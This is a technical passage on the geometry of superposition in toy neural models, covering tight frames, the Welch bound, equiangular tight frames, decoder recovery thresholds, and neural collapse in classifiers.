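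One of them occurs in the sweep itself, at sparsity 0, where every feature is always active. The squared projections on every hidden direction then add up to 1, as shown earlier, so F is the identity matrix and the dimensionalities add up to exactly m. The vectors can still be 1,024 short arrows with no pattern, so a full sum at sparsity 0 doesn't show whether the features form polytopes.

Even random vectors come close if there are enough of them. Two random unit vectors in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so with k such vectors each has dimensionality of roughly 1/(1 + (k−1)/m). The sum is then about k/(k+m−1) of the maximum:

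| Random unit vectors | Dimensions | Sum as a share of m |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 16 | 99% |
| 1,024 | 128 | 89% |
| 1,024 | 512 | 67% |
| 60 | 30 | 67% |

The sum is therefore a weak test for a narrow model that stores most of its features. It is a much stronger test for a model that stores only two or three features per dimension, because there a nearly full sum rules out a random scatter. The small shortfall at high sparsity is also ambiguous, since a loose scatter of many vectors would produce one too.

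Ruling out a random scatter still does not establish small shapes. Nanda's two rotated sets of m perpendicular unit vectors have the frame operator 2I (twice the identity), just like m antipodal pairs. Scherlis and colleagues proved a more general result: for any list of n numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to m, there is a tight frame of n vectors in m dimensions with those dimensionalities. Their construction uses two operations on matrices with perpendicular rows of length 1, for which D_i is simply the squared length of column i:

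- Adding a column of zeros and rotating it together with an existing column keeps the rows perpendicular and of length 1. By choosing the angle, one can divide that column's dimensionality between the two in any proportion.
- Any such matrix with m rows and n columns extends to a square one with n perpendicular rows. The n − m new rows form a matrix in which each dimensionality D_i has become 1 − D_i.

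Repeating these operations produces every permitted list. For example, five features in three dimensions can have dimensionalities 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. No smaller subset of these numbers adds up to a whole number, so the features cannot be split into perpendicular groups. The sum rule therefore does not predict the clusters found at 1/2, 2/3 and 2/5 in the 2022 experiment.

Equal fractions do not determine the arrangement either. Five unit vectors in a plane can form a pentagon, or they can form an equilateral triangle plus two perpendicular vectors. The triangle contributes 3/2 to the frame operator in every direction and the perpendicular pair contributes 1, so the total is 5/2 and all five features have dimensionality 2/5, as in the pentagon. The pentagon should give the ReLU model a lower loss, because the sum of the squared positive overlaps over all pairs is 0.48 for the pentagon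 and at least 1.13 for the alternative, whatever the angle between its two parts.

The simplex is the exception, with one qualification. Suppose d + 1 unit vectors form a tight frame in d dimensions. Their Gram matrix is then (d+1)/d times a projection that removes a single direction c of the (d+1)-dimensional feature space:

WᵀW = ((d+1)/d) (I − ccᵀ)

Every diagonal entry is 1, so every c_i² must be 1/(d+1). The inner product between any two different vectors is then either 1/d or −1/d. Reversing the vectors for which c_i is negative makes all these inner products −1/d, so the vectors form a regular simplex. The tight-frame condition therefore identifies a simplex only up to reversals. A triangle with one vector reversed satisfies it, as do two features with identical vectors. Ivanov and colleagues exclude these cases by also requiring the vectors to add up to zero.

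For every other shape, they compare the eigenspaces of the group's Gram matrix with those expected from a proposed symmetry. This can distinguish arrangements with the same frame operator, such as the cube and the square antiprism, which both have dimensionality 3/8, but it requires the overlap between each pair of features and a candidate shape to test.

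## The Welch bound and equiangular tight frames

Among all sets of n unit vectors in m dimensions, tight frames have the smallest total overlap. This minimum sets a lower limit on the largest overlap between any two vectors. Arrangements that reach the limit spread their directions as evenly as possible, but the ReLU model often has a lower loss with a different arrangement.

### The least possible total overlap

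For unit vectors, the diagonal entries of the frame operator F add up to n, and a tight frame has F = (n/m)I. The distance between F and this ideal matrix, measured as the sum of the squared differences between their entries, is

‖F − (n/m)I‖² = Σ_{i,j} (W_i·W_j)² − n²/m

The terms with i = j contribute 1 each, or n in total. Moving them to the other side gives

Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)² = n(n−m)/m + ‖F − (n/m)I‖²

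The sum counts every pair of vectors twice. The last term is never negative, so the total squared overlap is at least n(n−m)/m. Only tight frames reach this minimum, because the last term is zero only for them. Fickus and Mixon (2015) use this argument in *Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames*. Shi and colleagues derive the same bound from the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix.

The triangular bipyramid exceeds the minimum only slightly. The squared inner products of its five vectors in three dimensions sum to 3.5 over ordered pairs of distinct vectors, while the minimum is 10/3. The difference of 1/6 arises because the eigenvalues of the frame operator are 3/2, 3/2 and 2 instead of 5/3 each.

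Shi and colleagues consider uncorrelated features with mean 0 and equal variance σ², each read along its own unit vector without a bias or a ReLU. The expected squared error is then σ² times the total squared overlap. For six features in three dimensions, this error is at least 6σ². The best linear readout reduces it to 3σ², the same error as storing three features and dropping the other three. A tight frame also reaches this lower error when features are read along their own vectors, if all the vectors are multiplied by √(m/n). The error of a linear model therefore gives no reason to prefer one tight frame to another.

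### From the total to the largest overlap

The coherence μ of a set of unit vectors is the largest absolute inner product between two different vectors. There are n(n−1) ordered pairs, so the average squared overlap is at least (n−m)/(m(n−1)). The largest cannot be smaller than the average, which gives the Welch bound:

μ ≥ √( (n−m) / (m(n−1)) )

The bound is named after Lloyd Welch, who published it in 1974 in a study of signals that should interfere as little as possible. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call it the Welch–Rankin bound, because Rankin's 1955 work on packing caps on a sphere also contains it. When n is much larger than m, the bound is close to 1/√m.

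A set of vectors meets the bound only if its total overlap is as small as possible and all its overlaps have the same absolute value. Such a set is an equiangular tight frame, or ETF.

| Shape | n | m | Total squared overlap | Minimum total | Coherence | Welch bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
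| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.809 | 0.612 |
| Square antiprism, h² = 1/3 | 8 | 3 | 13.33 | 13.33 | 0.805 | 0.488 |

The first three shapes are simplices, and every simplex is an ETF with coherence 1/m. (Simplices also appear in the final layer of trained classifiers, a pattern known as neural collapse.) The pentagon and this antiprism are tight frames, but their overlaps are unequal, so they do not reach the Welch bound.

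An arrangement that misses the Welch bound may still have the lowest coherence attainable. Strohmer and Heath, in *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication*, call any set with the lowest attainable coherence a Grassmannian frame, whether or not it meets the bound. The pentagon is an example. Coherence ignores the sign of an overlap, so it depends only on the lines through the vectors. Among any five lines through a point in a plane, two are at most 36 degrees apart, so the coherence of five vectors in a plane is at least the cosine of 36 degrees, about 0.809. The pentagon's neighboring lines are exactly 36 degrees apart, so it attains this minimum.

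Coherence, like dimensionality, therefore stays the same when we reverse vectors, but the false signals can change greatly. If we reverse some of the pentagon's vectors so that all five lie at 0, 36, 72, 108 and 144 degrees, the sum of the squared positive overlaps over all pairs rises from 0.48 to 2.90.

### Which ETFs exist

In m dimensions, where m is at least 2, a real ETF has at most m(m+1)/2 vectors. To prove this, we can turn each vector into the matrix W_iW_iᵀ. These matrices are symmetric with m rows, so they belong to a space of m(m+1)/2 dimensions. The inner product of two of them, the sum of the products of their entries, is (W_i·W_j)². This is 1 for a matrix with itself and μ² for two different matrices. The squared length of a combination with coefficients c_i is therefore

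(1−μ²) Σ c_i² + μ² (Σ c_i)²

If μ is below 1, this is zero only when every c_i is zero. The n matrices are then linearly independent, so n cannot exceed the dimension of their space. In one dimension μ is always 1, so the proof fails, which is why the antipodal pair can exceed the bound, with two vectors where the formula would allow one.

At most three vectors can be equiangular in a plane, and at most six in three dimensions. So no arrangement of five features in a plane or eight in three dimensions can meet the Welch bound.

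Most of the pairs (m, n) within the limit are impossible too. Apart from perpendicular sets and simplices, Fickus and Mixon list these conditions for real ETFs:

- If n ≠ 2m, both √(m(n−1)/(n−m)) and √((n−m)(n−1)/m) must be odd integers.
- If n = 2m, then m must be odd and 2m − 1 must be a sum of two squares.

Six vectors in three dimensions, ten in five and 16 in six all satisfy the conditions, and these ETFs exist. In four dimensions, no ETF has more vectors than the simplex. An ETF of n vectors in m dimensions also yields one of n vectors in n − m dimensions, by the same extension to a square matrix that Scherlis and colleagues used to turn each D_i into 1 − D_i. For example, the ETF of 16 vectors in six dimensions gives one of 16 vectors in ten.

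The 2022 experiment used 30 dimensions, where the first quantity is √(30 + 870/(n−30)). This is not an odd integer for any n above 31, and the case n = 60 fails because 30 is even. So the only real ETFs in 30 dimensions are 30 perpendicular vectors and the simplex with 31. The idealised alternative to fifteen pentagons would be 75 vectors whose overlaps all have size 0.142, the Welch bound for 75 vectors in 30 dimensions. That arrangement does not exist, so any actual arrangement of 75 vectors must have at least one larger overlap.

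The conditions are necessary but not sufficient. They allow 76 vectors in 19 dimensions and 96 in 20, but other proofs have ruled out both. Working with the AI model GPT-6, Djaljapayan, Liao and Yu (2026) proved a stronger result in *Real equiangular lines in dimensions 18–20 and sharp fixed-angle bounds*. The largest sets of equiangular lines, tight or not, have 57 lines in 18 dimensions, 72 in 19 and 90 in 20. The general limit m(m+1)/2 would allow 171, 190 and 210. The maximum is now known for every dimension up to 41.

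Verma (2026), in *A symmetric conference matrix of order 86*, constructed a real ETF of 86 vectors in 43 dimensions, which had been the smallest unsettled case with n = 2m. The toy model's weights are real, but with complex numbers the limit rises to m² vectors. Fickus, Jasper and Mixon (2026), in *The Singer–Zauner gap for equiangular tight frames*, prove that no complex ETF has a number of vectors strictly between m² − m + 1 and m².

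### Six vectors in three dimensions

Apart from perpendicular sets and simplices, the smallest real ETF in more than one dimension comes from the icosahedron. Its 12 corners form six opposite pairs, and taking one corner from each pair gives six unit vectors. Any two of them have inner product ±1/√5 ≈ ±0.447. The Welch bound for six vectors in three dimensions is √(3/15), which also equals 1/√5.

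The octahedron also has six vectors in three dimensions. Each vector has inner product −1 with its opposite and 0 with the other four. In both arrangements, a vector's squared inner products with the others add up to 1. The ETF has five terms of 1/5, and the octahedron has a single nonzero term of 1. The total over ordered pairs is therefore 6 in both, the frame operator is 2I, and every feature has dimensionality 1/2. But the coherence is 0.447 for the ETF and 1 for the octahedron.

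For the ReLU model, the important difference between the octahedron and the ETF is the signs of their overlaps. The octahedron has no positive overlaps, but the ETF must have some, because the octahedron is the only set of six unit vectors in three dimensions without an acute angle. Reversing some of the ETF's vectors can reduce the number of positive overlaps, but only to five of the 15 pairs. If p pairs are positive and s are negative, the squared length of the sum of all six vectors is 6 + 2(p − s)/√5. This cannot be negative, so s − p is at most 6.7. Since p + s = 15, s − p is odd and therefore at most 5, which means p is at least 5. One corner of the icosahedron together with the five neighbours of the opposite corner has exactly five positive pairs.

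| Measure | Octahedron | Six icosahedron diagonals | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total squared overlap | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| Dimensionality of each feature | 1/2 | 1/2 | Tie |
| Coherence | 1 | 0.447 | Diagonals |
| Largest signed inner product | 0 | 0.447 | Octahedron |
| Coulomb energy | 9.985 | 10.633 | Octahedron |
| Squared positive overlaps, ordered pairs | 0 | 2 | Octahedron |

(For the last three rows, the diagonals have the signs with five positive pairs.)

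Minimizing coherence spreads lines apart, while the Tammes and Thomson problems spread points apart. The ends of the icosahedron's six diagonals are its 12 vertices, which are an excellent arrangement of 12 points. Keeping only one end of each diagonal leaves six points that are closer together than they need to be.

In the toy model, the octahedron reproduces any single active feature exactly, without a bias. In the ETF, a single active feature can cause false signals of 0.447 times its value. A bias can suppress these false signals only by distorting true ones, so the octahedron has the lower loss when features are sparse enough. Elhage and colleagues give the same reason for the preference for negative overlaps in their trained models.

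The comparison changes if two on/off features can be active together and the decoder can be any function of the hidden vector. In the octahedron, three of the 15 pairs consist of opposite features, which cancel, so no decoder can recover them. In the ETF, every input with at most two active features has its own hidden vector. Any three of the six vectors are linearly independent, so two such inputs could share a hidden vector only if W_i + W_j = W_k + W_l for four different features. This would require six terms, each ±1/√5, to sum to −2, which is impossible because √5 is irrational. The best packing of six features in three dimensions therefore depends on the decoder, the values the features take and the number that can be active at once.

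### How many active features a decoder can recover

Ivanitskiy and colleagues make this choice explicit. They use on/off features and the toy model's decoder, which succeeds on an input if its outputs are non-zero for the active features and zero for all the others. In the worst-case version of the problem, one bias vector must work for every input with at most k active features. The largest k for which such a bias vector exists is the arrangement's recovery threshold.

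Whether a given k is possible depends on two extremes for each feature i:

1. If feature i is off, up to k other features can push its readout upwards. The bias must cancel the sum of its k largest positive overlaps.
2. If feature i is on, up to k − 1 others can push its readout downwards. The squared length ‖W_i‖², less the k − 1 largest negative overlaps in absolute value, must still exceed what the bias removes.

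A suitable bias exists exactly when, for every feature i, the k largest positive overlaps and the absolute values of the k − 1 most negative ones add up to less than ‖W_i‖². If a feature has fewer overlaps of one sign, the missing terms count as zero.

The threshold is 2 for a triangle, where the condition is (k−1)/2 < 1, and 3 for a tetrahedron. It is 1 for the antipodal pair, the octahedron, the pentagon, the antiprism and the six diagonals. The six diagonals have lower coherence, but this does not raise the worst-case threshold for this decoder, although another decoder could recover any two active features from them.

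Larger ETFs can guarantee recovery of more active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a real ETF with n > m + 1 has a threshold of ⌊⌈1/μ⌉/2⌋. An ETF of 50 vectors in 25 dimensions has μ = 1/7, so it guarantees recovery of any three active features. With three active, interference can add up to 3/7 to an inactive feature's reading and subtract up to 2/7 from an active one's, for a total of 5/7. With four, the total is 4/7 + 3/7 = 1, and it must stay below 1 to guarantee recovery. Twenty-five antipodal pairs also store 50 features in 25 dimensions with dimensionality 1/2, but they guarantee recovery of only one active feature.

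The factor of one half arises because the overlaps have mixed signs. A simplex has only negative overlaps, so the first extreme disappears and the threshold is ⌈1/μ⌉ = m. Reversing vectors in a larger ETF cannot make nearly all its overlaps negative. The proof uses a correspondence between ETFs and certain highly regular graphs. If we reverse vectors until one feature has only positive overlaps, every other feature has the same number of negative ones. Two features with too few overlaps of one sign would contradict that number. In the ETF with 50 vectors, all but at most one feature must have at least 12 overlaps of each sign, whichever vectors we reverse.

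The same kind of ETF recovered six active features in the earlier illustration, with a bias of −6/7, but only three are guaranteed because recovering six depends on which features are active. The bias silences every inactive feature, since six overlaps of 1/7 add up to at most 6/7. But an active feature's readout is 1 plus five terms of ±1/7, so it stays positive after the bias is added only if at least three of the five terms are positive. The six features in the illustration met this condition, but many other sets of six would not.

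### Typical inputs

Worst-case inputs may be rare. Ivanitskiy and colleagues therefore also study features that are active independently with probability p. For unit vectors, they choose the bias so that the readout of feature i is

x_i − 1/2 + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j)(x_j − p)

The sum is noise with mean zero, and the decoder succeeds if the noise stays between −1/2 and 1/2 for every feature. The variance of the noise is at most p times the sum of the squared overlaps of feature i, and that sum is n/m − 1 for a tight frame. Coherence, the largest overlap, adds only a smaller correction, because a single large overlap can still change the noise sharply. So the sum of squared overlaps matters most for typical inputs, and coherence matters most for the worst ones.

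With a low-coherence tight frame, the decoder can recover on the order of m/log n active features with high probability. In the worst case it can recover only on the order of √m, because μ cannot be much below 1/√m when n is at least 2m. Random vectors do slightly worse than ETFs in the worst case. For Gaussian random vectors, the proven lower bound on the number of recoverable features is of order √(m/log n).

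The advantage for typical inputs appears only in large models. For an ETF with n = 2m and a failure probability of at most 1 per cent, the two theorems give these numbers:

| Features (approximately) | Dimensions | Any set of active features | Random sets, average number active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 3 | No guarantee |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 71 | 70 |
| 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 707 | 6,200 |

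These are guarantees, so actual decoders may do better, especially on random inputs. Antipodal pairs cannot match the last row, because with a million pairs and 6,200 active features, about ten pairs on average have both members active, and those members cancel each other.

Both theorems describe what a given arrangement can do, not what training produces, and an arrangement that succeeds in their sense need not have a low loss. For sparse on/off features in antipodal pairs, the expected squared error is p² per feature, as the example of two features in one dimension showed. With an ETF of 2m vectors and the bias of the random-input theorem, the outputs must be doubled to bring active features back to about 1. This also doubles the noise, so the error is about 4p² per feature. A smaller bias narrows the gap, but it must still exceed the typical noise, which requires many dimensions. The ETF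 is better at identifying which features are active, but in small models antipodal pairs can still have the lower squared error, which is what the toy model is trained to minimise.

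## The simplex in neural collapse

Image classifiers also form simplices, although the networks usually have more dimensions than they need. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained networks to sort images into classes and kept training them after they stopped making mistakes on the training images. During this extra training, the last layer approached a regular simplex with one corner for each class. The paper calls this pattern neural collapse.

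In such a classifier, all the layers except the last turn an image into a vector h with m entries, its activation. The last layer computes one output per class, Wᵀh + b, and the network picks the class with the largest output. With n classes, W has n columns, and column W_c is the weight vector of class c. This is the readout of the toy model without the ReLU. (Papers on neural collapse call the activations "features", which is a different use of the word.)

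### Four changes in the last layer

| Part | Change late in training | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| NC1 | Activations of the same class converge to their average, the class mean | Spread within classes relative to spread between them |
| NC2 | The class means, measured from their common centre, approach the corners of a simplex | Variation in length; average gap between the cosines and −1/(n−1) |
| NC3 | The weight vectors line up with the class means | Distance between the two sets after rescaling |
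| NC4 | The network picks the class whose mean is nearest | Share of test images on which the two rules disagree |

Papyan and colleagues used seven standard image datasets, from handwritten digits to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with the same number of training images in every class. They trained three types of network on each, minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. For each of the 21 combinations they tried 25 learning rates (ten for ImageNet), 480 training runs in total, and reported the network with the best final test accuracy. The measures fell towards zero during training, and much of the change came after the networks had stopped making training errors.

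Test accuracy rose over the same period in 18 of the 21 networks and fell in the other three, by as much as 2.7 percentage points. The median change across all 21 was a rise of 0.35 points. The paper presents better generalisation as a benefit of the geometry, but a rise that coincides with collapse does not show that collapse caused it. *CÆNL* (2026) cites an analysis of shallow networks by Hong and Ling in which collapse occurs alongside poor generalisation.

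Two of the four parts of neural collapse follow from the other two. Papyan and colleagues proved that if the activations have collapsed to a simplex, the best linear classifier has weight vectors that point along the class means. This classifier assigns an activation h to the class with the nearest mean, because the means all have the same length, so the one with the largest inner product with h is also the closest to h. The proof assumes the simplex and doesn't explain why it forms.

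### Why a simplex and a bias bring the loss to zero

*Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (Mixon, Parshall and Pi, 2020) treats the activations entering the last layer as free variables. In this unconstrained features model, training can move each image's activation h anywhere, as if the lower layers were flexible enough to produce any vector. The loss is the squared distance between the last layer's output, Wᵀh + b, and a target vector with a 1 for the image's class and 0 for the others.

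Suppose each activation equals the weight vector of its class, and the n weight vectors form a simplex with squared length 1 − 1/n. Any two of them then have inner product −1/n. An image's output is therefore 1 − 1/n for its own class and −1/n for every other class, and adding a bias of 1/n to every output makes these exactly 1 and 0. With ten classes, the outputs are 0.9 and −0.1 before the bias of 0.1 is added.

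Perpendicular unit vectors with no bias also bring the loss to zero, so zero loss alone does not single out the simplex. The difference arises during training. Mixon and colleagues analysed gradient descent from very small starting weights, with n classes and N images per class. At first, the bias approaches 1/n with an error that shrinks like e^(−nNt), while the weights grow only like e^(√N·t). With three classes and three images each, the exponents are −9t and about 1.7t. The bias therefore fits the average label before the weights have grown much, leaving the weights to fit only the deviations from that average, which form a simplex. The proof that training ends at the simplex covers starting points in a particular subspace, but in their simulations other small starting points also ended close to it.

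Weight decay, a penalty on squared lengths, also favours the simplex. The smallest penalty needed to produce a given table of outputs is proportional to the sum of the table's singular values, which is n − 1 for the simplex and n for perpendicular vectors. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) shows that when the bias is penalised too, the class means still form an exact simplex as long as the bias penalty is no higher than a threshold. Above the threshold, they shift gradually towards a perpendicular set, which they reach when the penalty is infinite and the bias is zero. The two shapes differ only by a shift of the origin. For example, the tips of three perpendicular unit vectors form an equilateral triangle, and measuring them from the triangle's centre gives a simplex.

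With the cross-entropy loss, no bias is needed, because adding the same number to every output does not change the probabilities. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, proved that every optimal solution is a simplex if the classes are equally large, m is at least n − 1, and the average squared lengths of the weight vectors and activations are bounded. The result does not hold if another norm of the activations is bounded instead.

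These models leave out the lower layers. *CÆNL* cites proofs that some deeper versions favor lower-rank solutions over collapse. It also cites proofs that certain ResNets and transformers collapse approximately, and more closely as depth increases. According to *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026), ordinary training does not enforce the full pattern in practice.

### More classes than a simplex can hold

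A simplex with n corners needs n − 1 dimensions, so m-dimensional features can form a simplex for at most m + 1 classes. With more classes, no arrangement can reach zero squared loss, because the matrix of target outputs has rank n, while Wᵀh contributes at most rank m and the bias at most rank 1.

Language models choose among far more words than they have dimensions. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, studied such cases with the cross-entropy loss, keeping all weight vectors and activations at length 1 and dividing the outputs by a temperature τ. Their argument has three steps:

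1. As τ approaches 0, the loss depends only on the worst margin, meaning the smallest amount by which any image's correct output exceeds another output.
2. For a given class c, the best activation points towards W_c from the nearest point of the convex hull of the other weight vectors. The margin then equals the distance from W_c to that hull.
3. The best weight vectors therefore make the smallest of these distances as large as possible. Jiang and colleagues call such a set a softmax code.

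The Tammes problem uses the distance between two points instead of the distance to the hull. Jiang and colleagues proved that the two problems have the same solutions in a plane, where they are regular polygons, and for up to m + 1 classes, where they are simplices. They conjectured that this always holds. If that is true, and no point in either kind of solution has room to move, the activations must equal the weight vectors, as in NC3.

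To test the theory, they narrowed the last layer of a ResNet to ten dimensions and trained it on 100 classes of images. At small temperatures, the smallest distance to the hull approached the best possible value, and test accuracy was higher than at large temperatures.

When there are too few dimensions for a simplex, it also matters which class goes where. The best arrangement of four classes in two dimensions is a square. In all five runs of a network trained with two dimensions on cars, trucks, cats and dogs, cats and dogs took neighbouring corners. Fixing them at opposite corners gave a test accuracy of 89.95 per cent, compared with 91.90 and 92.13 per cent for the other two assignments.

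Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026) settled the conjecture for m + 2 to 2m classes in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*. In this range, the softmax codes are exactly the sets of unit vectors with no acute angle between any two, which are also the optimal spherical codes. The paper proves that every vector in such a set is at distance exactly 1 from the hull of the others, whereas an acute angle would put some vector closer than 1.

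Many arrangements meet this condition, and which has the lowest cross-entropy depends on the temperature. Among the softmax codes, the best arrangement always consists of n − m simplices in perpendicular subspaces. At high temperatures the simplices are as equal in size as possible, while at low temperatures one is large and the rest are antipodal pairs. For six classes in four dimensions, the best arrangement is two triangles at high temperatures and a tetrahedron with an antipodal pair at low ones. Evaluating their formula puts the switch near τ = 0.5, and temperatures used in practice can be as low as 1/30. At low temperatures, the loss comes mostly from perpendicular pairs of vectors, because obtuse pairs contribute almost nothing. Two triangles have nine perpendicular pairs, while a tetrahedron with an antipodal pair has eight and therefore a lower loss.

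The best arrangement for more than 2m classes is known only in special cases such as the plane.

### Unequal classes

The simplex also depends on the classes being equally large. Fang and colleagues considered data with a few large classes and a few small ones, each large class having R times as many images as each small one. Solving their model numerically, they found that the weight vectors of the small classes move closer together as R grows and become identical at a finite value of R, which they named minority collapse. Once the vectors are identical, the network gives all the small classes the same probability, whatever the image. They proved only that the differences between these vectors shrink to zero as R tends to infinity.

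They then looked for the effect in real networks. In two ten-class datasets, they kept three, five or seven classes large and removed images from the remaining small classes. In both kinds of network they trained, the angles between the small classes' weight vectors fell to zero once R was large enough. For one network, the threshold calculated from the model closely matched the observed one.

*Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, 2022) found that part of the pattern survives imbalance. With vanishing weight decay, the product of weights and activations is always the simplex table, with 1 − 1/n for the correct class and −1/n for the others. The weight vectors and activations are factors of this table, and with unequal classes neither set has to form a simplex. For ten classes, five of them with 100 times as many images as the others, the cosine is 0.34 between the weight vectors of two small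 classes and −0.15 between those of two large ones. With equal classes, every cosine is −0.11. Here the small classes merge only as R goes to infinity, so minority collapse at a finite R depends on the cap on lengths. The geometry changes again if activations cannot be negative, according to *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024).

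Minority collapse gives several classes the same vector, whereas the toy model drops its least valuable features by shrinking their vectors to zero.

### Comparison with superposition

| | Neural collapse | Toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Each vector represents | A class | A feature |
| Active in one input | Exactly one class | Any number of features, with varying values |
| Hidden vector h | Learned, in principle free | Fixed by W as a sum of feature vectors |
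| Dimensions | Usually at least n − 1 | Fewer than n |
| Output | Linear, then squared error or cross-entropy | ReLU, then squared error |
| Useful bias | 1/n with squared error, to supply the average | Zero or negative, to remove false signals |

A shared explanation is plausible because the two problems are nearly the same when only one feature is active. If feature i has value 1 and the rest are zero, the toy model's hidden vector is W_i, and its output is ReLU(WᵀW_i + b). The unconstrained features model has the same target, but its output is Wᵀh + b, without the ReLU. Its h is optimized freely instead of being set to W_i, but after collapse h still lies along the weight vector.

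The results of Alcala and colleagues extend the match to as many as 2m vectors. Their softmax codes are exactly the sets of unit vectors with zero ReLU energy. This energy is the interference left in the toy model when one feature is active and the biases are zero. Five classes in three dimensions should therefore form a triangular bipyramid, an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues found for features.

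The sums of feature vectors in superposition also have a counterpart in neural collapse. *Neural Collapse in Multi-label Learning with Pick-all-label Loss* (2023) studies images with several correct labels. After collapse, the mean activation for a set of labels is a scaled average of those for the single labels, although nothing in the model forces this.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues nevertheless "view the neural collapse phenomenon as distinct from superposition", despite what they call qualitative similarities. They don't argue for this view in detail, but it carries some weight because one of them, Dustin Mixon, co-wrote the papers on the unconstrained features model, generalised collapse and the orthoplex regime.

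One reason to agree is that the original form of collapse involves no shortage of dimensions. A classifier with ten classes often has hundreds of dimensions in its last layer, and the simplex uses only one fewer dimension than perpendicular vectors would. With 1,000 classes, the cosine between any two vectors in the simplex is about −0.001, so they are almost perpendicular. NC2 does not require the class means themselves to overlap, because perpendicular class means satisfy it once their average is subtracted.

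The simplex arises for different reasons in neural collapse and in the toy model. In the squared-error model of collapse, the bias of 1/n works only because every image has exactly one class. An input with no active feature would produce 1/n on every output instead of zero. The toy model relies on the ReLU instead, and its loss on inputs with one active feature favours antipodal pairs over larger simplices. Triangles and tetrahedra can have an advantage only when several features are active at once, which never happens in ordinary classification.

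Beyond 2m vectors, the two problems can have different solutions. In the earlier example of 75 features in 30 dimensions, each vector of the fifteen pentagons lies 0.69 from the hull of the others. A better softmax code keeps every vector at least 0.75 from the hull of the others. In 16 of the dimensions, take the unit vectors in both directions along every axis, together with the rows of a 16-by-16 Hadamard matrix (entries ±1, perpendicular rows) divided by 4, and their negatives. These 64 vectors have no inner product above 1/4. Antipodal pairs add 28 more in the other 14 dimensions, and any 75 of the 92 vectors form such a code. A classifier at low temperature should therefore not form pentagons in separate planes, although pentagons did appear in the trained toy models.

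## Unequal importance and sparsity

The pentagons in the trained models formed from features that were all alike. Elhage and colleagues tested what happens when features differ, using the smallest case, five features in two dimensions with activation density 0.05, and changing the density of only one feature. The other four moved away from that feature when it became more frequent and towards it when it became rarer. Below a certain density, the pentagon disappeared, and the best solution was two antipodal pairs at right angles, with the rare feature's vector at zero.

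### Why the pentagon stretches and then gives way

The one-active loss accounts for both effects. Let the biases be zero, and let features i and j have densities p_i and p_j and a positive inner product. Each one causes a false signal in the other whenever it is active alone, so the pair adds roughly

(p_i + p_j)(W_i·W_j)²/3

to the loss. A more frequent feature makes all its own overlaps more expensive, and the best arrangement gives it more room. If one feature's density q falls below the density p of the others, its overlaps become cheaper and its neighbours can close in. But the factor p + q only falls from 2p to p, because a rare feature still receives false signals from its common neighbours. The loss from dropping it, about q/3, falls all the way to zero. At some point the room it takes up costs more than storing it saves.

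The closed formula of Chen and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the threshold. In a regular pentagon with the best common length and bias, a feature that is active alone has an average squared error of 0.016, while a dropped feature has 0.333 when active. The pentagon's loss is therefore 0.016(4p + q), and the loss of the two pairs is q/3. These are equal when q is about a fifth of p, or 0.01 in this experiment. This estimate needs two corrections. Letting the pentagon deform lowers its loss and so lowers the threshold, while inputs with two active features raise it, because such features disturb each other more in a pentagon than in two perpendicular pairs.

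The rare feature's vector cannot shrink gradually to zero. Suppose we add the fifth feature to the two pairs as a short vector of length ℓ. Wherever it points, its squared positive overlaps with the other four add up to ℓ², so the false signals increase the loss by (p + q)ℓ²/3. Representing the feature this faintly reduces the loss by only about 2qℓ²/3. The net change is about (p − q)ℓ²/3, which is an increase whenever the fifth feature is rarer than the others. A short vector is therefore worse than none, but a long one may be better, so the best solution jumps between a long vector and none.

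Physicists call such a change first-order. Two separate solutions exchange places as the best one, so the lowest loss stays continuous but its slope changes abruptly. Here each extra activation of the fifth feature adds about 0.33 to the loss while the feature is dropped, and only a few hundredths once it is stored. Gradient descent in two dimensions often ended in a solution that was not the best, so Elhage and colleagues fit each model several times and kept the fit with the lowest loss. When they also plotted the rejected fits, they got a separate loss curve for each shape and could see the curves cross.

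### Why pentagon vectors are longer than 1

The corners of the trained pentagons lie outside the unit circle because the extra length offsets the negative bias. With a bias of −β, the model outputs ‖W_i‖² − β when feature i has value 1 and no other feature is active, so exact reconstruction requires ‖W_i‖² = 1 + β.

Chen and colleagues worked out the exact best values for regular polygons in the one-active case:

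| Shape | Length | Bias | Squared length | Overlap of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pentagon | 1.170 | −0.282 | 1.370 | 0.423 |
| Hexagon | 1.321 | −0.618 | 1.744 | 0.872 |

The pentagon's bias removes only two-thirds of the largest false signal. The squared length of its vectors is also greater than 1 + β = 1.282, the value that would make the output exact for a feature value of 1. Features take values between 0 and 1, and a steeper line fits that whole range better, with output that is too low for values below about 0.76 and too high above it. Elhage and colleagues gave the length that compensates for the bias as ‖W_i‖ = 1/(1 − b_i). With a bias of size 0.282, this gives 1.39, which is close to the squared length of the pentagon's vectors and well above their length, so the formula seems to be missing a square.

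One interpretation is that distance from the unit circle mainly measures positive interference, and the table is consistent with this. The corners of a stretched pentagon have different amounts of interference, so their distances from the origin also differ.

With zero biases, making one feature less important changes the one-active loss exactly as making it rarer does. When biases are allowed, the two changes have different effects. The importance I_i multiplies the whole error of output i, so for given weights the best bias for feature i does not depend on its importance. It does depend on the feature's density, because the bias distorts feature i when that feature is active and removes false signals when others are active. The best bias is therefore more negative for a rarer feature.

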